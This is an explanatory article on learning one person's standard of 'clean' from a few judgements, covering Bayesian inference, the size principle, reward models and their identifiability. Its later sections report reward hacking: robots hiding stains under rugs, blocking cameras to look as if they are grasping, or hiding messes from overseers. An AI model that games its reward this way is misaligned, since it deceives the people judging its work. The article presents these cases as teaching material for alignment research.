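# Learning what a task means to a particular person from a few judgements

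## Why must an agent learn what "clean" means to one person?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices, ratings and corrections, instead of following a specification that a programmer wrote in advance. One problem in this field is learning a single person's standard for when a single task is done well. The system (an *agent*, if it also acts) receives a handful of that person's reactions and must then behave acceptably in situations the person has never commented on. This is also a problem in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

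A robot has just tidied a living room. Every book is on its shelf and every toy is in its box, but there is dirt on the floor, and the owner calls the room messy. Her remark is a *judgement*, one piece of feedback from the person. It could depend on many *features* of the room, such as dirt on the floor, objects out of place or a smell from the kitchen. The rule or weighting she uses to judge the room from its features is her *personal standard*. She may never have put it into words, and the robot has no way to look it up. The robot can only consider possible standards, each of which is a *hypothesis*. Perhaps dirt alone makes a room messy for her, perhaps either dirt or clutter does, or perhaps she dislikes where the cushions went. Her remark rules out the hypothesis that only misplaced objects count, but many others remain possible.

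To act on what it has learned, the agent uses a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outcomes by how well the agent expects the person to like them. It then chooses actions that lead to high scores. But the function may track a *proxy*, something that matches what the person wants in the cases seen so far but isn't what she wants. Suppose the robot gives higher scores to floors with fewer dark specks in its camera image. In the rooms the owner has judged so far, the specks were dirt. On a speckled carpet, the robot will keep scrubbing even when the carpet is clean.

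### How far people differ

Psychologists have measured how much people agree on the meanings of ordinary words, and found less agreement than one would guess. A manufacturer therefore probably can't ship a robot with a single standard of "clean" that suits everyone.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals and the other half about US politicians. Each participant got one target word, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other words from the same set. For each pair, they picked the word more similar to the target, deciding, for example, whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Every question appeared twice so that the researchers could tell real differences between people from careless answering. Participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two different participants gave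 the same answer only 50% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

A second experiment asked about features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others then answered yes or no to questions such as whether a finch is smart. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but opinions were split on whether seals are graceful.

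Marti and colleagues estimated how many meanings a word has by grouping participants who gave similar answers. Their statistical method determined the number of groups from the answers, adding a group only when it improved predictions enough to justify the extra complexity, given how often individuals contradict themselves. They then estimated the number of meanings in the whole population with a technique ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. They found at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings for even common nouns. The chance that two random people share a meaning ranged from around 14% to 70% across animals and was lower for politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, the senior author, Celeste Kidd, put it at about 12% for "penguin".

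People mostly do not notice this variation. On every question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their guesses stayed near two thirds at almost every level of real agreement, even for answers that hardly anyone else gave, and rose only when real agreement passed about 80%. For a household robot, this may matter more than the variation itself, because an owner who assumes that any sensible listener shares her idea of "clean" has no reason to explain it.

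These numbers need careful interpretation, because asking whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch brings out differences that might never matter in conversation, and nobody confuses penguins with albatrosses. All the participants were in the United States. Some of the disagreement about seals may really be about the word "graceful", as Marti and colleagues concede. People also agree on clear cases. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) describes a classic experiment in which William Labov varied the height and width of vessels. People agreed on which were cups and which were bowls at the extremes, but disagreed in between. A tidy room with a dirty floor is a similar in-between case for the word "clean".

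For household mess there is more direct evidence, though it comes from a study about something else. Pessin and Munger (2026), in *Beyond Text*, wanted to know how gender shapes expectations about housework. They showed 2,994 US respondents five AI-generated pictures of rooms each and asked, on a slider from 0 to 100, how messy each room was. Tidy rooms got a mean of 2.86, and almost nobody rated one above 20. Messy rooms spread people out:

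| Room shown | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 2.86 | 12.1 |
| Messy, with adults' things | 76.7 | 21.8 |
| Messy, with children's things | 81.0 | 17.7 |

Some respondents gave plainly messy rooms low scores, while others moved the slider to the maximum. Part of the spread comes from the pictures, which included both kitchens and living rooms, and both cheap and expensive furniture. Part of it may come from how people use a slider, since two people with the same impression of a room might choose 60 and 90. The study also varied whose belongings made the mess, and it did not compare clutter with dirt. It therefore shows that people rate messy rooms differently, but not how much their underlying standards differ.

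Interviews show differences of the second sort, in what counts rather than how much. *The Meaning of “Hygiene” and Its Linked Practices* reports that, for residents of a low-income urban community in Bangladesh, a clean room did not always require water, but it did require a tidy bed and furniture. Their word for hygiene also covered holiness, which they maintained by washing according to religious rules. The owner in the living-room example would be unhappy with how a robot trained there treated the floors. The anthropologist Mary Douglas made the general point decades earlier in *Purity and Danger*, where she wrote that there is "no such thing as absolute dirt".

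### Why an average will not do

A single reward model trained on everybody's judgements can average away the differences between people. Suppose half of a robot's customers hate dirt but don't mind clutter, and the other half feel the reverse. A model fitted to both groups will give about the same score to a dirty but orderly room as to a spotless but cluttered one. The robot then has no reason to mop first or to sort first, and it serves neither group. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same problem in chatbots, where one user prefers formal answers, another prefers casual ones, and the shared reward model gives the two styles nearly equal scores.

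The usual way of tuning language models has this weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company collects comparisons between pairs of outputs, fits one reward model to them and trains the language model to score well on it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that a few thousand annotators, who disagree a good deal with each other, stand in for billions of users.

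*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a test of shared judges, in which researchers trained several reward models to predict human ratings of personalised answers. The predictions reached a rank correlation of only around 0.3 with the ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. Better models might raise that somewhat. But the trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so no single judge could match them all, and the paper suggests reward models specific to each user as one way forward.

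In Housekeep, a dataset in which crowdworkers marked where household objects may go, different annotators often accepted different places for the same object. To build a test from it, *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) took the most frequent place for each kind of object and treated the result as one consistent user, who keeps pans in the top cabinet. This is reasonable for a benchmark but would be a poor way to tidy a kitchen, because the composite user need not match any of the annotators.

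Averaging separately for men and women, the obvious smaller groups to try for mess, does not help. Pessin and Munger found no evidence that men and women rate messiness differently, and Thébaud, Kornrich and Ruppanner (2021), in *Good Housekeeping, Great Expectations*, had already found the same with photographs. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) argues that guessing people's cleanliness preferences from personal traits may also be discriminatory, because a person's identity does not cause those preferences. It gives the example that some blind people arrange household objects very carefully so that they can find them, and a robot that moves things according to a general idea of neatness makes their homes harder to use. But needs vary a great deal among blind people.

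A common standard is still useful. Nearly everyone in the room-rating study recognised a tidy room, and a robot could safely learn that much from strangers. But where people disagree, a robot that follows the average will leave some owners dissatisfied.

### Why people cannot simply write their rules down

The agent could instead ask the owner for her rules, but one problem is how many she would have to give. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five older adults about which chores a robot should take over. They found little agreement between the participants (an average kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and calculated that each person would need about 76.5 explicit rules for every 100 scenarios.

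Patience often isn't enough to fix that, because people don't know their own rules. Martí and colleagues give the example of Justice Potter Stewart, who in a 1964 obscenity case before the US Supreme Court admitted that he could not define pornography and added, "I know it when I see it". Most people can likewise tell at once whether a room is messy, but would struggle to state the test they used.

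A person may not yet have formed some of the rules when the agent asks. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studies screens on which an AI system places small prompts inviting the user to express a preference. In its user study, participants traced 63% of 169 rated preferences to seeing the prompt, rather than already having the preference in mind. These accounts are self-reported and the setting was software, so the figure should not be applied to kitchens. The pattern fits other work. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that people who use interactive tools to write criteria for judging a language model's output revise those criteria as they inspect the output. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user, includes "triggered" preferences, which the user forms only once the agent reveals a relevant fact, so asking beforehand cannot elicit them. For example, an owner who has never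 lived with a robot may discover only on the first morning that she minds it moving the post.

Judgements avoid much of this, since the owner only needs to look at a room and react. But they are less explicit than a rule, which covers every room it applies to. The agent has to work out from her judgement of one room which rule, if any, she was applying.

### The cleaning robot in alignment research

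Well before household robots were capable enough to fail in these ways, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described how an imaginary office-cleaning robot might go wrong. If the designer rewards it for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes, cover a mess with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. If the designer notices that offices get cleaner as the robot uses more bleach, and so rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Adding rules does not solve the problem either, because the designer can penalise the robot for knocking over a vase, but a room holds too many similar objects for anyone to list.

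Amodei and colleagues describe a problem close to that of the owner and her floor. The true objective might be how happy a user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. No one can supply that assessment for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The researchers thought such signals could be very useful, provided the agent also learned when they hold. In the household case, that depends partly on who is asking. Visible dirt is a fair proxy for the standard of the owner who called the orderly room messy, but it is useless for someone who cares only that things are in their places.

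In most of the 2016 examples, a designer has an outcome in mind but fails to capture it in a formal objective. With a personal standard, the problem starts earlier, because the designer doesn't know what the person wants and may never meet her.

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on Arbital, describes two ends of a spectrum of how much an agent might learn about a person to close that gap. In *ambitious value learning*, the AI learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. It might take steps the person would never have chosen, because those steps serve what the person really wants. In *narrow value learning*, the AI learns the subgoals the person is pursuing at the moment, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without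 introducing others. It may correct mistakes that the person would recognise as mistakes, but it does not pursue wildly different plans of its own.

Learning what one owner means by a clean room is narrow value learning, so the agent doesn't have to solve the ambitious version. That would require answers about population ethics and technologies nobody has foreseen. People are unsure and contradict themselves on these questions, and Christiano doubts that a single notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases. He also says it is unclear how to solve the ambitious problem even with unlimited computing power. He sets a lower bar for the narrow version. Where a person's preferences are vague or inconsistent, the system only needs to do at least as well as a human would and make changes that people would reliably accept as improvements.

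The argument against stopping at narrow learning is that a sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and somebody will want to use them. An AI that knows only how its user likes her appointments arranged has little basis for judging such a plan. In a reply published on Arbital, Christiano argues that narrow learning reaches further than it seems to. A machine could learn "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" as a subgoal, and use all its abilities to pursue it, without a theory of what makes a good life. A machine that understands someone's short-term aims could also help that person deliberate with fewer errors, and people with capable assistants might form the sophisticated plans themselves. The first of these arguments depends on the machine learning a robust version of "meaningful control", a phrase at least as open to disagreement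 as "clean". Christiano expected effective narrow learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly simpler to control, though he added that nobody yet understood the relationship very well.

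## How much can a few judgements reveal?

The owner in the living-room example said that an orderly room with a dirty floor was messy. To see how much her robot can learn from that judgement, suppose that only two yes-or-no features of a room could matter to her: whether the objects are in place (O) and whether the floor is free of dirt (F). Suppose also that the robot is considering four hypotheses about what she means by "clean". She might require only O, only F, both, or at least one of the two.

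| Room | O | F | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and spotless | clean | clean | clean | clean |
| Tidy but dirty | clean | messy | messy | clean |
| Untidy but spotless | messy | clean | messy | clean |
| Untidy and dirty | messy | messy | messy | messy |

She might have judged two other rooms first, calling a tidy, spotless room clean and an untidy, dirty one messy. All four hypotheses fit both judgements, so the robot would have learned nothing about which one she meant. When she then called the tidy but dirty living room messy, that would have ruled out O and "either", since the room would be clean under each of them. F and "both" would remain. They differ only over an untidy room with a spotless floor, so the robot cannot tell which she means until she judges such a room. Feedback like this is *sparse*, meaning that there are so few judgements that different standards fit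 all of them.

Striking out hypotheses in this way assumes that she never makes a mistake. Bayes' rule drops that assumption. It starts from a *prior*, which is how probable the agent holds each hypothesis to be before it hears from this person, and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, the probability that she would give this judgement if the hypothesis were true:

P(hypothesis | judgement) = P(judgement | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

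Suppose each hypothesis has a prior of 0.25 and she misjudges one room in ten. She then calls the tidy but dirty room messy with probability 0.9 if her standard is F or "both", and with probability 0.1 if it is O or "either". Multiplying by the prior gives 0.225 for each of the first two hypotheses and 0.025 for each of the others. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives posteriors of 0.45 each for F and "both" and 0.05 each for O and "either". The first two judgements don't affect the result because they had the same likelihood under all four hypotheses.

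How much a judgement reveals depends a good deal on which room it is about. If she now calls a second tidy but dirty room messy, F and "both" rise to about 0.494 each, and they will stay equal however many such rooms she calls messy. If she instead calls an untidy but spotless room clean, that single judgement raises F from 0.45 to 0.81 and lowers "both" to 0.09.

### Why the prior does most of the work

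The robot began with only four of the possible hypotheses. Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of room, and a standard can count each kind as clean or messy, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 standards. Most of the other twelve are perverse, like the one that counts a room as clean only if it is both untidy and dirty. A robot that started with all sixteen would have needed the first two judgements to narrow them to the four in the table. The robot in the example had excluded the other twelve before she spoke, so those two judgements taught it nothing.

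With n features, there are 2^n kinds of room and 2^(2^n) possible standards. Three features allow 256 standards, and five allow about 4.3 billion. An error-free judgement can at best halve the list, so a robot that rules out nothing beforehand needs at least 32 judgements to find one standard among 4.3 billion. Five features also make exactly 32 kinds of room, so the robot would have to ask about every kind and would then have nothing left to predict. After 31 judgements, two standards would remain possible, and they would disagree about the one kind of room she had not seen. If one judgement in ten is wrong, each carries at most about 0.53 of the information in an error-free one, and the minimum rises to about 60.

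A robot can therefore generalise only if it treats some standards as more probable than others from the start. If it assumes that the owner insists on some of the five features and ignores the rest, 32 standards are possible instead of 4.3 billion. Five error-free judgements, each about a room with a single fault, are then enough to identify the owner's standard, 27 fewer than the robot would need without the assumption.

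Ruling out standards in advance can also keep the robot from learning the right one. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the owner says. If she excuses clutter on weekdays but not at weekends, the robot that allows only 32 standards will never learn this and will settle on whichever of the 32 fits best. People's real standards may well be this irregular, given how many rules the older adults in Patel and Chernova's study would have needed. A safer prior gives complicated standards a small probability instead of none, but the robot then needs more judgements.

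### Learning from examples the person chose

Children face the same problem when they learn words. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog" has to work out whether the word covers Dalmatians, dogs, animals or spotted things, and usually does so after very few examples. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains this with a strong prior and a particular likelihood. The prior allows only groups that belong to a family tree of categories, such as Dalmatians within dogs within animals. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the strength of this prior with 15 toys, which can form more than 30,000 different sets, of which the model considers 12.

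The likelihood is what Xu and Tenenbaum call the *size principle*. If someone picks n examples at random from everything the word covers, the probability of getting those particular examples is

P(examples | hypothesis) = (1 / size of the hypothesis)^n

provided that the hypothesis covers all of them, and zero otherwise. A narrow hypothesis spreads its probability over fewer things, so it gives each of them more. Four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant any dog, though they do not rule that meaning out.

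An owner could teach her robot this way by showing it three rooms that she considers clean, all of them tidy and spotless. The size of each hypothesis is the number of kinds of room that are clean under it, which is one for "both", two each for O and F, and three for "either". With three examples, the likelihoods are 1, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/27. Starting from equal priors, "both" then has a probability of about 78%, O and F about 10% each, and "either" about 3%. After one example, "both" would have had a probability of only 43%.

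These figures treat the four kinds of room as equally common. If untidy but spotless rooms are rare in her house, their absence from her examples isn't surprising. Nobody can count all the dogs in the world, so *Word learning as Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Xu, 2000), an earlier version of the work, used people's ratings of how different a category's members are as a stand-in for its size. On that measure, one Dalmatian as an example favours "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by about 4 to 1, and three favour it by about 65 to 1.

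The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. Perfors, in *Bayesian inference in word learning*, distinguishes *strong sampling*, in which a teacher who knows the concept picks examples of it, from *weak sampling*, in which the learner picks things and asks the teacher to label them. The size principle applies only under strong sampling. If the robot chose the three rooms and the owner said "clean" each time, her standard had no influence on which rooms came up. All four hypotheses predict the same answers, so each stays at 25%.

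A household robot could easily misapply the size principle, because most of the judgements it hears are about rooms it has just cleaned. Suppose it always tidies and mops before it asks, and the owner says "clean" ten times. If it misapplied the principle, it would be 99.8% sure that she insists on both, even though it has learned nothing about her standard.

People seem to notice the difference, though less than psychologists first thought. In a companion study by the same two psychologists, 14 adults gave a new word a narrower meaning when a teacher had picked all three examples than when they had picked two of the three themselves. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank (2016) repeated the experiment five times with nearly 1,200 people in total, and found a statistically significant effect in two of the five. They pooled the repetitions with the original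 experiments and estimated a difference of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the 1.49 first found in adults.

### Do people follow the size principle?

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the principle by showing 22 students photographs of one or three objects with an invented name, such as "fep", and asking them to pick the other feps from 24 further photographs. After seeing a single Dalmatian, green pepper or yellow truck, the students chose 76% of the objects from the wider everyday category, such as other breeds of dog. After seeing three Dalmatians, peppers or trucks, they chose only 16%, although the extra examples had ruled nothing out. When the three examples were different breeds of dog, the figure was 91%.

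The researchers then tested 36 three- and four-year-olds with real toys, asking "Is this a fep?" about ten toys in turn. Children who had seen one example said yes to 40% of the toys from the wider category, and those who had seen three closely matching examples said yes to 6%. The one-example group had heard the word three times for the same toy, so the difference came from the number of objects, not how often the children heard the word.

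Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, suspected that memory and attention were responsible for this narrowing. People can closely compare three Dalmatians shown side by side, so they notice the details the dogs share. When the researchers showed photographs side by side, adults narrowed the word's meaning as before. But when they showed the examples one after another, for a second each, adults generalised more broadly from three examples than from one. Even six examples did not narrow the meaning, although the size principle predicts that six should narrow it much more than three.

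The challenge from Jenkins and colleagues is about prior knowledge. They simulated 1,000 children using Xu and Tenenbaum's model and found that the effect should grow as a child learns more categories. They then repeated the toy experiment and had parents fill in a checklist of the categories their child knew. The 41 children showed the effect overall, but it came entirely from the half who knew fewer categories. The other half generalised as broadly from three examples as from one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where coloured tape on two of the three example toys made it clear that the three were different objects.

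| Experiment | Chosen from the wider category after one example | After several similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, side by side | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, one after another | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, six, one after another | 40% | 52% (no significant difference) |
| Jenkins and colleagues, second experiment, children who knew fewer categories | 26% | 6% |
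| Jenkins and colleagues, second experiment, children who knew more | 25% | 35% (no significant difference) |

The conflict over timing now has a fairly good explanation. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each and reproduced both the original effect and its reversal. Of the four details they varied, only the order of the trials reliably changed the size of the effect. In their experiments that showed photographs one after another, Spencer and colleagues had put the trials with several examples first. Somebody who has just seen three green peppers may treat a single green pepper as the fourth, and so give the new word a narrow meaning too. When the single examples came first, the effect was large whether people saw the photographs together or one after another. The reversal is harder to explain, and Lewis and Frank call their account of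 it highly speculative.

The result from Jenkins and colleagues is still evidence against the model, although each comparison group had only about ten children. The second experiment also reused the one-example group from the first, so it was not a fully independent repetition. Studies in which learners met a word in separate situations, which is closer to how a robot hears its owner's remarks, also provide evidence against the effect. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell found that adults under those conditions kept to the broad meaning even after five narrow examples. Children did much the same in Wang and Trueswell's *Spotting Dalmatians* (2019), though the hint "It's a kind of dog" helped some of them.

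The size principle follows from probability theory, so a robot can use it whether or not preschoolers do, and a robot can easily remember six peppers. But all these experiments tested how people learn from examples, not how they choose examples to teach with. The principle assumes that the owner picks at random from everything she considers clean. An owner who wants to be clear may pick the most obvious case instead. Even if she cares only about dirt, she might well show the robot a room that is both tidy and spotless, because nobody could call it messy. Her three examples would then be no evidence for "both". The 78% therefore applies to an owner who picks at random, and the robot should probably be less confident with a real owner.

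### Comparisons between two rooms

Yes-or-no judgements also force the owner to draw a line between clean and messy, and she may not have one. She may find it easier to say which of two rooms she prefers. The usual way to learn from such choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every room a score, or reward, r and makes a choice more predictable the further apart the scores are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state it for whole sequences of behaviour. For two rooms it reads

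P(she prefers A to B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the room with the higher score. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she hardly ever picks the lower-scoring room. Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))), so only the difference between the two scores matters.

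Suppose an untidy but spotless room has a score of 2 for her, a tidy but dirty one has a score of 1, and β is 1. She then prefers the spotless room with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. If the spotless room's score were 3, the probability would be 88%.

The robot has to infer the scores from her choices. Suppose it considers two hypotheses. Under the first, a clean floor is worth 2 points and tidiness 1; under the second, the values are swapped. If she picks the spotless room once, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 73%. A second such choice raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. Comparing a perfect room with a filthy, cluttered one would not help the robot choose between the hypotheses, because the gap is 3 points under both. To fit a reward model with many adjustable parameters, engineers apply the same idea and look for the parameter values that make all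 the recorded choices most probable.

An owner who sometimes contradicts herself can reveal more than one who never does. If she always prefers the spotless room, the robot learns only that it scores higher, but if she prefers it 73% of the time, the formula also gives the size of the gap between the two scores. The gap matters when results are uncertain. If scrubbing a stain will probably remove it but might ruin the rug, the robot has to weigh how much better a clean rug would be against how much worse a ruined one would be. But as Skalse and colleagues point out, this benefit depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. After a handful of comparisons, the robot can't reliably tell whether she would choose the spotless room 73% or 95% of the time.

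### When many reward functions fit the same judgements

In the cases so far, more judgements would have helped. Skalse and colleagues asked what an agent could still not know about a person's reward function even with infinite data. They treat a source of data, such as comparisons or demonstrations, as a function f that turns a reward function R into what the agent observes. If f(R1) = f(R2), the agent can't tell R1 from R2, however much of that data it has. They treat the use of the reward function as a second function, g, which might, for example, return the best behaviour under that reward function. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result under g.

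Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a reward function gives the robot a point whenever it enters the kitchen and, when it leaves, takes back that point plus enough to offset the discounting in between. Over a long enough run, these extra rewards cancel out, so the ranking of courses of action from the same starting point stays the same. Researchers call such a change *potential shaping*. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the factor by which the robot discounts each later step. Comparisons between complete runs cannot detect potential shaping if Φ has the same value at every starting point, but potential shaping does not change the robot's best plan either.

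A reward function learned in one environment can fail in another. Suppose the robot learns by watching its owner mop, which leaves her floor shiny half the time and streaky half the time. She values shine at 4, streaks at 0 and an unmopped floor at 1. Mopping is worth 2 on average, so she mops. A reward function that swaps the values of shine and streaks gives the same average and the same behaviour, so the robot cannot rule it out by watching her. In a new home with better tiles, mopping produces shine nine times out of ten. Mopping is now worth 3.6 under her true values but 0.4 under the swapped ones, which is less than the value of an unmopped floor. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action's effects differ between two environments, a reward function that fits the first perfectly can give that action any value in the second.

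Comparisons avoid this problem, because the owner can look at a shiny floor and a streaky one and say which she prefers. But they don't reveal her preferences in situations that could not arise in the environment where she made the comparisons. If she has only judged rooms with hard floors, a reward function that gives absurd scores to carpets fits all her judgements. Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. Here that means asking her about other kinds of room, since more judgements of hard floors would not rule out the absurd scores for carpets.

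### Separating what a person wants from her mistakes

Variety does not remove the second limit. The robot in the first example assumed, rather than learned from the owner, that she misjudges one room in ten. If it had assumed that she misjudges nine in ten, the same three judgements would have pointed to different standards. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same weakness. It uses β and r only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. The formula therefore can't distinguish an owner who likes clean rooms and usually picks the room she prefers from one who likes dirty rooms and usually picks the room she likes less.

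*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general the problem is. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can define a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. So even an agent that could predict everything the owner will ever do would not know from this what she wants. If it maximised a reward function only because that function fits her behaviour, it could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

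Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest. In the first, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds. In the third, she wants the opposite and fails every time. Each adds only a little to a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of a person with goals, habits and blind spots takes longer. Reversing all the goals and all the reasoning in the realistic account produces another that is about as simple. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

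A designer can require β to be positive, which prevents the robot from concluding that its owner loves dirt and is failing to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann do not deny this, but they argue that the requirement is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot be learned from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

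The milder cases are more troublesome for a household robot. An owner who leaves the dishes overnight may not mind them, or she may mind but keep putting them off. Asking her helps only if the robot assumes something about how accurate her answers are, because an answer is also behaviour that the robot has to interpret.

A mistake she repeats misleads the robot more than random mistakes do. Suppose she cares only about dirt but never notices the dirt under the sofa. On ten evenings the room is tidy but has dirt under the sofa, and she calls it clean. A robot that expects random mistakes in one judgement out of ten gives each of these judgements a likelihood of 0.9 under O and 0.1 under F. Ten evenings shift the odds towards O by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, although F is her real standard, and each further evening multiplies them by nine. To avoid this, the robot would have to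 assume that she judges only what she can see, which it can't learn from her ten judgements.

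## How does the agent come to learn the wrong proxy?

The owner who never looks under the sofa misleads her robot with mistaken judgements, but a robot can also learn the wrong proxy when every judgement is correct. Suppose an owner cares only about dirt on the floor and correctly labels fifty rooms as clean or messy. If the robot's camera could see all the dirt in each room, "no dirt on the floor" and "no dirt visible to the camera" fit her judgements equally well. These are *confounded features*, which always vary together in the cases judged, so the robot cannot tell from the judgements which one matters. A robot that learns the second will still predict her verdict on any room where the camera can see all the dirt.

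If someone spills red wine, a cleaning robot could mop up 95% of the stain, or drag the rug over it and hide all of it in a few seconds. A reward model that counts visible dirt gives hiding the stain a higher score, so the robot moves the rug, as Amodei and colleagues imagined their office robot might. The owner never judged a room with a stain under the rug, because no such room existed until the robot made one. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those in which it acts. Here the robot causes the shift itself by searching for whatever scores highest.

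Testing the reward model on more of the owner's judgements would probably not expose the error. If one room in a thousand has a rug over a stain, a model that is wrong only about those rooms is right 99.9% of the time. But a robot that maximises the model's score will put a rug over any stain it can't mop up. This is an example of *reward misidentification*, in which a reward model accurately predicts held-out judgements (ones the designers kept back for testing) but leads to bad behaviour when an agent maximises its score.

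A wrong reward function that fits the judgements doesn't always do harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 2 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two. If the robot has time to clean either the attic or the other two rooms, it will pick the attic, the worse choice. In this setting, a proxy is dangerous exactly when it ranks some two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the true reward. If the attic were worth 3 to the owner and the other rooms 1 each, the same proxy would never rank a worse set above a better one.

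### Early warnings

The usual method for learning a reward from comparisons took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). An agent acted in a simulated world, while a person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network used the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward function from all the choices so far, and the agent learned by trial and error, or *reinforcement learning*, to score higher under that function. Because these processes ran at the same time, the person kept judging the agent's latest behaviour. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

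Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies became very long. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another failure, which fresh feedback did not prevent. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators judged wrongly because they saw only the camera's view. Adding thick white lines to the scene fixed this case by making depth easier to judge. An owner who checks on her robot through its camera feed would be fooled in the same way if it covered a mess with a rug.

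### Accurate reward models that lead to failure

Evidence of this kind was mostly anecdotal until Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks. In reaching, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in scratching, it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward function, which a program used to label the comparisons in place of a human, so the researchers could measure exactly how wrong the learned reward was.

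To get a range of good and bad behaviour, they trained an expert agent on the true reward and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They paired up 324 recordings of this agent, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward model to the labels, tested it on 1,770 comparisons between other recordings, and trained a new agent to maximise the reward model's output. They repeated the experiment with 780 and 7,140 comparisons.

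| Task | Test accuracy (52,326 comparisons) | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 0.928 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The reward models ranked more than nine in ten new pairs correctly, yet two of the three agents trained on them almost always failed. Poor training of the agents does not explain this. In feeding, the agent trained on the learned reward function scored an average of 277 on it, while an agent that had trained on the true reward and almost always fed the person scored only 124. The first agent had learned to earn a high reward, but the learned reward function favoured behaviour other than feeding the person.

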